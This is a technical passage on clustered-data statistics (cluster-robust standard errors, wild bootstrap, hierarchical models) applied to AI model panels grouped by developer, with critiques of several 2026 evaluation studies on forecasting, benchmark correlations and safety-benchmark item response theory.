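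Neither study went below five groups, but the simplest case with three can be worked out exactly. Suppose three equally large families have evenly spaced values of a company-level predictor and their average errors are normally distributed. With many models per family, the CV1 t statistic is then twice the ratio of two independent standard normal variables, and the CV3 statistic is half that ratio. At the cutoff of 4.30 for two degrees of freedom, the false-positive rate is 28% for CV1 and 7% for CV3.

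### Small families and weak resemblance

Most simulations use dozens of observations per group, while many AI developers contribute only one or two models to a panel. Cameron and colleagues kept the number of groups at ten and varied the number of observations in each, which changed the false-positive rates little. The wild bootstrap's rate was 6.4% with two observations per group and 4.8% with 100, while CV1's rates were 13.7% and 11.5%. So having few models per family isn't a serious problem in itself, at least when all families are the same size.

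The resemblance of the predictor within groups matters more. These rates are for ten groups of 30, with 1.96 as the cutoff where the test needs one:

| Test at the 5% level | Predictor independent within groups | Predictor's ICC 0.5 | Predictor constant within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups ignored | 5.4% | 49.1% | 77.0% |
| CV1 | 10.3% | 12.9% | 18.3% |
| CV3 | 8.6% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 6.4% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

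In the first column, the most common correction for clustering is worse than no correction. Clustering doesn't distort the uncorrected standard error there, so the correction only replaces a good estimate with a noisy one.

The 26-model panel is close to this case because its capability scores have an ICC of only about 0.15. With a residual ICC of 0.5, ignoring developers in that panel would give about 8% false positives, as calculated earlier. CV1 with eight families and a cutoff of 1.96 would probably give more. Ignoring developers is riskier if slopes differ between them.

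### No number of families is always enough

MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed minimum number of clusters, though researchers often look for one. A well-known econometrics textbook suggests 42, partly as a joke. MacKinnon and colleagues write that CV1 with a t distribution can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. The difference depends mostly on how unequal the clusters are, in size or in other ways.

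MacKinnon and Webb (2015), in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Wildly Different Cluster Sizes*, measured the effect of cluster size by dividing 2,000 observations among 50 clusters. When the clusters were equal, CV1 with the t cutoff had false-positive rates between 5.0% and 6.7%, depending on the ICCs. They then made the cluster sizes proportional to the populations of the American states, so that the largest had 12% of the observations and was about 60 times the size of the smallest. The rate rose to as much as 10.7% when the predictor was constant within clusters, but never exceeded 6.8% when the predictor's ICC was 0.2. The wild bootstrap's rate stayed between 4.9% and 5.3% throughout.

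These figures predate a correction, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. MacKinnon and Webb (2019) disclosed in the paper's online appendix that an algebraic error in their programs had affected the published results. Other simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues cite also found more false positives as the largest cluster grew.

In the most extreme of those simulations, one cluster contained half of the sample, and CV1's false-positive rate rose with the number of clusters, approaching 50% with 201. A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose all members of the large cluster share an error $a$, and about 200 small clusters make up the other half of the sample. The small clusters' errors nearly cancel, so the average is wrong by about $a/2$. The large cluster's residuals are measured from this average, so they are only about $a/2$ too. Since the cluster has half of the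 weight, the standard error is about $|a|/4$. The t statistic is then close to 2 or −2 for almost any value of $a$, which is right at the cutoff, so the test rejects about half the time.

About half of all American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so studies of corporate law that cluster by state have one cluster much larger than the rest. In simulations with cluster sizes proportional to incorporations, CV1 and CV3 both rejected true null hypotheses too often, but the problem was much less severe with CV3.

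Alibaba supplies 31% of the models in the 26-model panel and 45% of the weight in the capability slope. This puts the panel between the state-population case and the Delaware case, but with far fewer clusters than either. Small families do little harm by themselves. In an example from MacKinnon and colleagues, 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behave much like 25 equal clusters. With five large clusters and 15 tiny ones, there are effectively only five. A leaderboard with 20 families should therefore count as having about five if five of them supply nearly all the models.

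### When the largest family never becomes negligible

The usual theory assumes that each cluster's share of a study shrinks as the study grows. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, worked out what happens if the largest clusters grow as fast as the study. They consider cluster sizes that follow a power law, where the probability that a cluster has more than $t$ members falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. City populations, for example, follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1. If $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance of the cluster sizes is infinite.

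Their simplest example is an average in which all the members of a cluster have the same value. If cluster $g$ has $N_g$ members with value $Y_g$, the average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_g N_gY_g}{\sum_g N_g}.$$

If the true average is zero and the values are unrelated to cluster size, each term in the numerator has variance $E[N_g^2]\,E[Y_g^2]$, which is infinite when $\alpha<2$. The central limit theorem, under which a sum of many independent terms is usually close to normal, then no longer applies. The largest cluster accounts for a substantial part of the total however many clusters there are.

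Chiang and colleagues prove a general version for regression. If the clusters' contributions to the slope have power-law tails with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the t statistic does not become normal even with unlimited clusters. A test that uses a cutoff of 1.96 then has a false-positive rate of 5.3% when $\alpha$ is 1.75, 8.7% when it is 1.5, and 25.0% when it is 1.25.

They also prove that the cluster bootstrap and the wild cluster bootstrap are inconsistent in this situation, meaning that their distributions don't approach the correct one as clusters are added. An older result about averages with infinite variance also applies to the cluster bootstrap. Its distribution depends heavily on the largest observed cluster, but the largest cluster in a new sample would be different, perhaps much bigger. The wild cluster bootstrap has a similar weakness because it keeps every cluster at its observed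 size.

A sign-flip test can be valid even when the bootstrap distribution is inconsistent. Ritzwoller and colleagues present a general proof that a test that flips the signs of independent, symmetric family contributions keeps its false-positive rate however unequal the families are. But real contributions may be asymmetric, and Chiang and colleagues found that the distortion grows as the tails become more lopsided.

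This is a common problem in economics. Chiang and colleagues examined 31 articles with clustered standard errors from two leading journals, and a test rejected $\alpha=2$ in 24 of them. A rougher check is to square the size of the largest cluster and divide by the total number of observations. Conventional theory requires this ratio to approach zero, but it was at least 1 in 17 of the 31 articles. In the 26-model panel it is $8^2/26$, about 2.5. Eight families are far too few to estimate $\alpha$, and the theorem describes what happens as the number of families grows without limit. The theorem is most relevant to leaderboards with hundreds of fine-tuned models, where a few popular base models may account for a large share.

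Chiang and colleagues propose two remedies. One computes the t statistic on many smaller sets of clusters and takes the cutoffs from those results. Each set must contain many clusters but only a small fraction of the total, which is impossible with eight clusters. The other divides each observation's weight by the size of its cluster. This is easy to do for AI models, but it changes the question because each developer then counts equally, rather than each model. Randomly discarding models from large families instead can bias the result if large families differ systematically from small ones.

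### Hierarchical models with few families

Political scientists have debated a similar problem, because surveys often cover thousands of people in only a few countries. *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?* (Stegmueller, 2013) simulated hierarchical models with few countries. Maximum likelihood gave biased estimates and intervals that were too narrow, especially when the effect of an individual characteristic depended on a characteristic of the country. Bayesian estimation was more robust and conservative.

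Elff, Heisig and colleagues (2021), in *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters*, showed that maximum likelihood estimates of the coefficients are unbiased in linear hierarchical models. They attributed the apparent bias in Stegmueller's simulations to noise and a flaw in the design. They agreed that the default intervals are too narrow, but corrected them without Bayesian methods, by combining restricted maximum likelihood (REML) with a t distribution that has suitable degrees of freedom.

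A company-level predictor shows why the fix works. If families are equal in size, the hierarchical model reduces to a regression on G family averages, and estimating its two coefficients uses two degrees of freedom. Maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared residuals by G instead of G − 2, which makes the standard error too small, and many programs then use 1.96 as the cutoff. The following false-positive rates assume normal errors and an estimated spread between families above zero.

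| Families | Maximum likelihood, 1.96 | REML, 1.96 | REML, t with G − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 8 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 8% | 7% | 5% |

Cameron and colleagues also found that, with ten groups, random-effects standard errors gave 9.2% false positives with the cutoff of 1.96, but 4.4% with the cutoff from a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. Stegmueller was therefore right to distrust the default intervals, which a better cutoff repairs, as Elff and colleagues argued. With three families, however, the t distribution has only one degree of freedom and the cutoff rises to 12.7 standard errors, which few real effects would reach.

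The fix doesn't help if the model is misspecified. When the size of the individual errors depended on the predictor, random-effects standard errors gave 26.1% false positives with five groups and still 18.0% with 30. A Bayesian model that assumed equal error variances could have the same problem.

With few families, the coverage of a Bayesian interval also depends on the prior for how much the slopes vary between families. In the earlier example, the slope estimates for five developers each have a standard error of 0.3. If the true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 95% interval for the average slope would capture the true value about 74% of the time with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1, and about 93% of the time with a scale of 0.5. If the true slopes were all the same, the wider prior would give about 99% coverage.

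In this example, the simple t interval from the five slopes has exactly 95% coverage whatever the spread. The Bayesian interval with the wider prior is about a quarter narrower on average when the true spread is 0.5. It is narrower because the prior adds information, so the extra precision is justified only if the prior is reasonable.

### From these simulations to AI models

No published simulation appears to use the family sizes and scores of a real panel of AI models. Estimates of accuracy therefore have to come from existing studies, whose data differ from AI panels in several ways.

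MacKinnon and colleagues warn that almost all simulations use one or a few predictors generated in a simple way, and that false positives increase with the number of predictors. Adding three predictors made little difference to Cameron and colleagues' clustered tests, but none of the three had any group component, whereas release date and model size in an AI panel are likely to vary by developer.

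The simulations also test regression slopes, whereas AI researchers often report rank correlations. Ranks limit the influence of extreme scores, which probably helps, but they also make families slightly dependent on one another. None of these studies measures the net effect of using ranks, or the effect of estimating the capability score from the same models.

A researcher can fill this gap for a particular panel by running a simulation. It would keep the real capability scores and families, generate safety scores with a chosen residual ICC and variation in slopes, convert them to ranks, and apply every candidate test. With ten thousand repetitions, the researcher could estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point. The ICC and the variation in slopes are unknown, so the researcher should try several values of each.

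Even an accurate test may have little power. When Cameron and colleagues added a real effect of 2% to the wage data, the wild bootstrap detected it in 11% of runs with six states and 25% with 50. For AI families, Fisher's formula implies that a true correlation of 0.6 between family averages would be significant about 17% of the time with five families, 34% with eight and 82% with twenty.

The last table gives approximate false-positive rates for tests at the 5% level. M marks measurements from Cameron and colleagues, C marks calculations under the stated assumptions, and E marks extrapolations from measurements at other numbers of groups or with other cutoffs. All the rates are for families of equal size, so CV1 in particular is likely to do worse in a panel with one dominant family.

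| Method | 3 families | 5 families | 8 families | 20 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV1, t with G − 1 | 28% C | 10% E | 9% E | 7% E |
| CV3, t with G − 1 | 7% C | 4% E | 5% E | 6% E |
| Cluster bootstrap, standard error and 1.96 | Unusable | 15% M | 13% E | 10% M |
| Cluster bootstrap, studentised | Unusable | 8% M | 8% E | 7% M |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, two-point weights, correct p-values | 0% C | 0% C | 5–6% E | 4.5% M |
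| t test on one slope per family, if slopes are normal | At most 5% C | At most 5% C | At most 5% C | At most 5% C |
| Shuffling family averages, if exchangeable | 0% C | 1.7% C | Just under 5% C | 5% C |
| REML, t with G − 2, company-level predictor | 5% C | 5% C | 5% C | 5% C |
| Bayesian average slope, half-normal prior of scale 0.5 | Depends on prior | 1–7% C | Depends on prior | Near 5% E |

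## What happens when published AI studies use these checks?

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models can make worse long-range forecasts, and they tested this result in more ways than most studies of this size. They ran 55 games of Freeciv, a strategy game, between computer players, stopped each one partway through, and gave language models a written report on the position. Each model then forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population at seven horizons, giving five percentiles for each. The score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, and its penalty grows with the size of the error.

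The rank correlation between capability and forecast accuracy was 0.67 at the nearest horizon but −0.42 across 28 models at the furthest, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. Merrill and colleagues argue that capable models detect growth and raise their upper percentiles to match, which makes their forecasts much less accurate when a war or conquest ends the growth.

The 28 models come from seven providers. OpenAI has ten, Anthropic five, xAI four, Google and Mistral three each, DeepSeek two and Meta one. The interval comes from 10,000 resamples that draw models individually, which treats OpenAI's ten models as unrelated. Every resample uses the same games and questions, and no interval in the paper resamples providers.

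The published capability scores give ranks with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.36 within providers, twice the 0.18 for capability ranks among the 26 chat models. If the residuals had an ICC of 0.5, Moulton's approximation would multiply the variance of the slope by 1.9. Summing the actual products of ranks within each provider gives a factor of only 1.2, because OpenAI's models range from the weakest in the panel to nearly the strongest, so an error they all share mostly cancels. Differences in slope between providers would be a bigger problem, because with the panel's uneven weights they average out only about as well as they would across five equally weighted providers.

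### Six answers from one panel

| Check | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling models | −0.42 (−0.72 to −0.02) | Whether the result is stable across models, if all are independent |
| Provider fixed effects | −0.76, compared with −0.51 without them | Whether the more capable models from one provider forecast worse |
| Leaving out each provider | −0.35 to −0.53 | Whether one provider creates the correlation |
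| Most capable model per provider | −0.54, p = 0.22, 7 models | Whether providers with stronger top models have worse forecasts from them |
| One model per release lineage | Median −0.61, 16 models | Whether near-duplicates create the correlation |
| Permutation within OpenAI | −0.80, p = 0.008, 10 models | Whether capability and accuracy are unrelated within OpenAI |

The fixed effects remove each provider's average, so the −0.76 is a within-provider correlation. It covers only the four question types where decline is common (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), so the comparable figure is −0.51, not −0.42. OpenAI's models account for about 63% of the within-provider variation in capability ranks, and Meta's single model for none. The p-value below 0.0001 is still calculated on the assumption that the models are independent once their provider averages are removed.

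A sign-flip test on one slope per provider would avoid that assumption. Six providers have at least two models, so the test's smallest possible p-value is 0.031. But Mistral's three models lie within one point of each other on the capability index and DeepSeek's two lie two points apart, so their slopes would be mostly noise.

The correlation stays negative whichever provider is left out. It ranges from −0.35 without Google to −0.53 without DeepSeek, and it stays significant in five of the seven cases. The jackknife can turn the seven results into a confidence interval, but Merrill and colleagues give only one other result exactly, −0.37 without OpenAI. Even if removing any of the other four providers changed nothing, the jackknife interval on Fisher's scale, with the t multiplier for seven providers, would run from −0.69 to −0.05. It would reach zero if each of those four removals moved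 the correlation by about 0.04. The published figures therefore aren't enough to determine whether a provider-level interval excludes zero.

The same calculation is less favourable for one of the paper's replications, which uses weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962. For forecasts 16 weeks ahead, resampling models gave an interval from −0.70 to −0.03. In the leave-one-out analysis, the full correlation of −0.40 weakened to −0.20 without Mistral and strengthened to −0.53 without DeepSeek. Those two results alone imply a jackknife interval at least as wide as −0.78 to 0.20. Part of Mistral's influence also comes from double counting, since two of its three entries are the same model under different names.

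Keeping one model per lineage, meaning a single release such as GPT-5 with its mini and nano versions, deals with such duplicates. Merrill and colleagues drew one model at random from each of the 16 lineages, 10,000 times, and every draw gave a negative correlation in both the game and the measles data. For the game, 90% of the draws fell between −0.76 and −0.46. This range reflects only the choice of model within each lineage, because every draw uses the same 16 lineages. For 16 independent models with a correlation of −0.61, Fisher's formula gives an interval of −0.85 to −0.16, which is more than twice as wide. That interval assumes the lineages are independent of each other, so it treats GPT-4o and GPT-5 as unrelated.

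The permutation test on OpenAI's models has a different weakness. It covers ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, and Merrill and colleagues argue that training after the base model is roughly constant within a provider, so that only capability varies. This is hard to accept for a series that includes both early chat models and models trained to reason at length before answering. The p-value of 0.008, which they estimated from 200,000 random shuffles, is good evidence that capability and accuracy go together among these ten models, but it doesn't show why they do or whether the same holds for another company's models.

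For Anthropic's five models, the correlation was −0.82 and the p-value was 0.13. The paper mistakenly describes 0.13 as the lowest p-value possible with five models. Two of the five are tied on capability, so the minimum is 4 arrangements out of 120, or 0.033. The p-value is 0.13 because 16 of the 120 arrangements give a correlation at least as extreme as the observed one. The result points the same way as OpenAI's but is weak evidence by itself.

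Results for different question types can also depend on each other. At the furthest horizon, the correlations were negative for all four question types prone to decline and positive for the other two. This pattern would have a probability of 1/64 if the six signs were independent coin tosses. The main text includes this figure, but according to an appendix it should not be used, because the same models forecast the same games in all six cases.

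### Changing the model instead of choosing it

Even a perfect provider-level interval would not show what causes the correlation, because capable models also tend to be newer and to have been trained differently. The paper has two kinds of evidence on the cause.

One check is to change the task. Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grow exponentially until an intervention stops them, and a control series that grows linearly before a similar fall. The correlation was −0.62 across 27 models on the epidemics and 0.61 across 30 models, nearly all the same ones, on the control. If a habit shared by one provider's models explained the negative correlation, it would have to make forecasts worse for one kind of series and better for the other.

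The second is a controlled comparison of four Llama 3.1 models from Meta. It includes the base model and the version trained to follow instructions at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All four continued the same 100 epidemic series and 100 straight-line series. The table gives the average error 210 steps ahead, after dropping the most extreme 10% of series at each end.

| Series and model size | Base model | Instruction-trained | Ratio |
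|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 70 billion | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 360 |
| Epidemic, 405 billion | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Straight line, 70 billion | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Straight line, 405 billion | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The very large errors occur when the models forecast continued exponential growth long after the epidemic has peaked. The larger base model's error was about 22 times that of the smaller one, so size made the forecasts worse even without instruction training. Instruction training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

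One company made all four models, so differences between providers can't explain these results. That makes them better evidence about causes than any version of the correlation, but only for a single model family. The p-values, which are below 0.001 for each effect of size or training on the epidemics, are calculated with the series as the sample, so they support claims about new epidemics of this kind and not about another developer's models. The comparison also used a different format, with the models continuing a list of numbers instead of stating percentiles. The two sources of evidence partly complement each other, because the experiment isolates two causes in one provider's models, while the correlation covers seven providers but doesn't isolate a cause.

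### Resampling the data instead of the models

A study can have thousands of test questions and still compare very few models. In *OMNIVCBENCH*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do better on multiple-choice questions about figures from cell biology papers also write better open answers about those figures. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.964.

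Li and colleagues computed two intervals for the correlation across 11 models. Resampling the models gave 0.77 to 1.00. Resampling the source papers, with all their questions, gave 0.93 to 0.97, about a fifth as wide. The second interval describes how the correlation among these same 11 models would change with questions from other papers. Li and colleagues note that resampling papers does not increase the number of independent models.

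The study has fewer than 11 independent models, because three belong to the Qwen3-VL family and one of those is a fine-tuned copy of another. Li and colleagues sorted the models into seven families before running a leave-one-out check, and Pearson's correlation stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 whichever family they removed. But this check can't reveal the split between four large proprietary models, which score well on both tests, and seven small open models, which score badly on both. Removing any one family leaves both groups in place, and the gap between them keeps the correlation high. Among the four proprietary models alone, the correlation was 0.21. Four models are too few to estimate the true value with any precision, but the high overall correlation is weak support for using the cheaper test to rank the leading models.

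In other studies the clusters are datasets. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compared methods that use past records to estimate how well a new rule for allocating a limited budget would have worked. One method reweights the records, and another combines reweighting with a predictive model. Reweighting alone had a relative error that was 0.015 larger on average, and resampling five datasets gave an interval from 0.005 to 0.027. Li warns that the interval is narrow because the gaps within datasets are similar, and that five clusters provide little information.

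The warning may be too weak. The paper's median errors give gaps of −0.001, 0.002, 0.009, 0.016 and 0.037 on the five datasets. These gaps allow only a rough check, because they are differences between medians, whereas Li resampled paired differences. A t interval based on them runs from −0.006 to 0.031, and a sign-flip test gives p = 0.125. The direction is plausible, but five datasets are too few to be sure it holds for datasets in general.

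In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predict individual people's ratings of texts in 46 datasets. They found larger errors for people who often disagree with others. The datasets form 16 clusters, or families, and the algorithms form six. The researchers resampled the dataset families 10,000 times. For the algorithm families, they cited Cameron and colleagues' warning about small numbers of clusters and left out one family at a time instead, which never changed the conclusion.

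That was a sensible choice, but it doesn't give an interval for a new family of algorithms. Neither does the main interval, 0.016 to 0.033 around a coefficient of 0.025, because it groups errors by dataset-person pair and dataset-algorithm pair, and so treats two algorithms from the same family as unrelated. With six families, multiplying the standard deviation of the leave-one-out coefficients by about 2 would have given a jackknife standard error without any further model fitting.

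| Study | Models or methods | Unit resampled for an interval | Check on model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | 28 models, 7 providers | Models | Leaves out each provider; keeps one model per lineage |
| Li and colleagues | 11 models, 7 families | Models; separately, source papers | Leaves out each family |
| Li | 6 estimation methods | 5 datasets | None |
| Lowmanstone and colleagues | 15 algorithms, 6 families | 16 dataset families | Leaves out each family |

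### Do larger panels add families or only relatives?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. The models come from at least ten developers, based on the model families they give as examples.

Their method comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability $\theta_m$ for each AI model and a difficulty $b_j$ and discrimination $a_j$ for each question, where the probability that model $m$ gives the safe answer to question $j$ is

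$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

The abilities are independent draws from one normal distribution, and the equation has no term for developer or base model.

Across the 134 models with complete scores, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a similar refusal test, correlated at 0.89, which shows that the two benchmarks measure similar things. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

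How much information 134 models carry depends on how many developers made them. If $n$ models come from $G$ developers of equal size, Moulton's formula gives an effective number of models for a slope of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n/G-1)\,\rho_x\rho_u},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_u$ are again the ICCs of the predictor and the residuals. As $n$ grows with $G$ fixed, this approaches $G/(\rho_x\rho_u)$ and goes no higher. The table assumes a residual ICC of 0.5.

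| Models | Developers | Effective models, predictor ICC 0.15 | Effective models, predictor ICC 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 10 | 69 | 33 |
| 268 | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| 134 | 20 | 94 | 55 |
| 268 | 20 | 139 | 65 |

An ICC of 0.15 matches the ICC of the capability scores in the panel of 26 chat models. Refusal depends more directly on company policy, so its ICC may well be higher. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of models from the same ten developers adds the equivalent of three independent models. Spreading the original 134 models over twenty developers instead adds the equivalent of 22.

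The strongest correlations can remain high despite this loss. The interval for the correlation of 0.89 is 0.85–0.92 with 134 independent models and 0.79–0.94 with 33. A moderate correlation becomes much less certain. For the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench (another refusal test) and Health-ORSC (a test of harm in medical contexts), the interval widens from 0.46–0.68 to 0.30–0.77.

Including several models from the same developer also affects tests of prediction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose informative questions using a random 75% of the models, then measured how well those questions recovered the full scores of the other 25%. If a developer has 13 models in the panel and one is in the test group, the chance that the other 12 are there too is below one in ten million. The test therefore shows how well the questions work for new models from developers whose other models helped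 choose them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted the statistical model separately to two random halves of the panel. On HarmBench, the most discriminating questions in one half kept 76% of their discrimination in the other. Most developers probably have models in both halves, so the figure could be lower for developers outside the panel.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, worked on a similar problem with capability benchmarks, predicting a model's full score from as few as 5% of the questions. One of their datasets has 448 models from a public leaderboard, and in a typical setting their method learns from 30 source models. Yang and Chen found 45 model families on a later version of such a leaderboard. If those families were equally large, 30 randomly chosen source models would include another model from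 the tested model's family about half the time. The chance would be higher for a model from a large family.

A held-out-family test removes this advantage. The researcher sets aside all of one family's models, repeats every step, including the choice of questions, on the remaining families, and then predicts the held-out family's scores. Repeating this for each family gives one error per family, and those errors show how well the method works for a new family. The test requires correct family labels.

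The same test works for a correlation between safety and capability. A researcher can fit the line on all developers but one, use it to predict the safety scores of the omitted developer's models from their capability, and compare the errors with those from predicting the other developers' average. If, for most developers, the line does no better than the average, the correlation is of little use for predicting the safety of a new developer's models, however small its p-value. The 28 forecasting models would allow seven such comparisons, although the one for Meta would depend on a single model.
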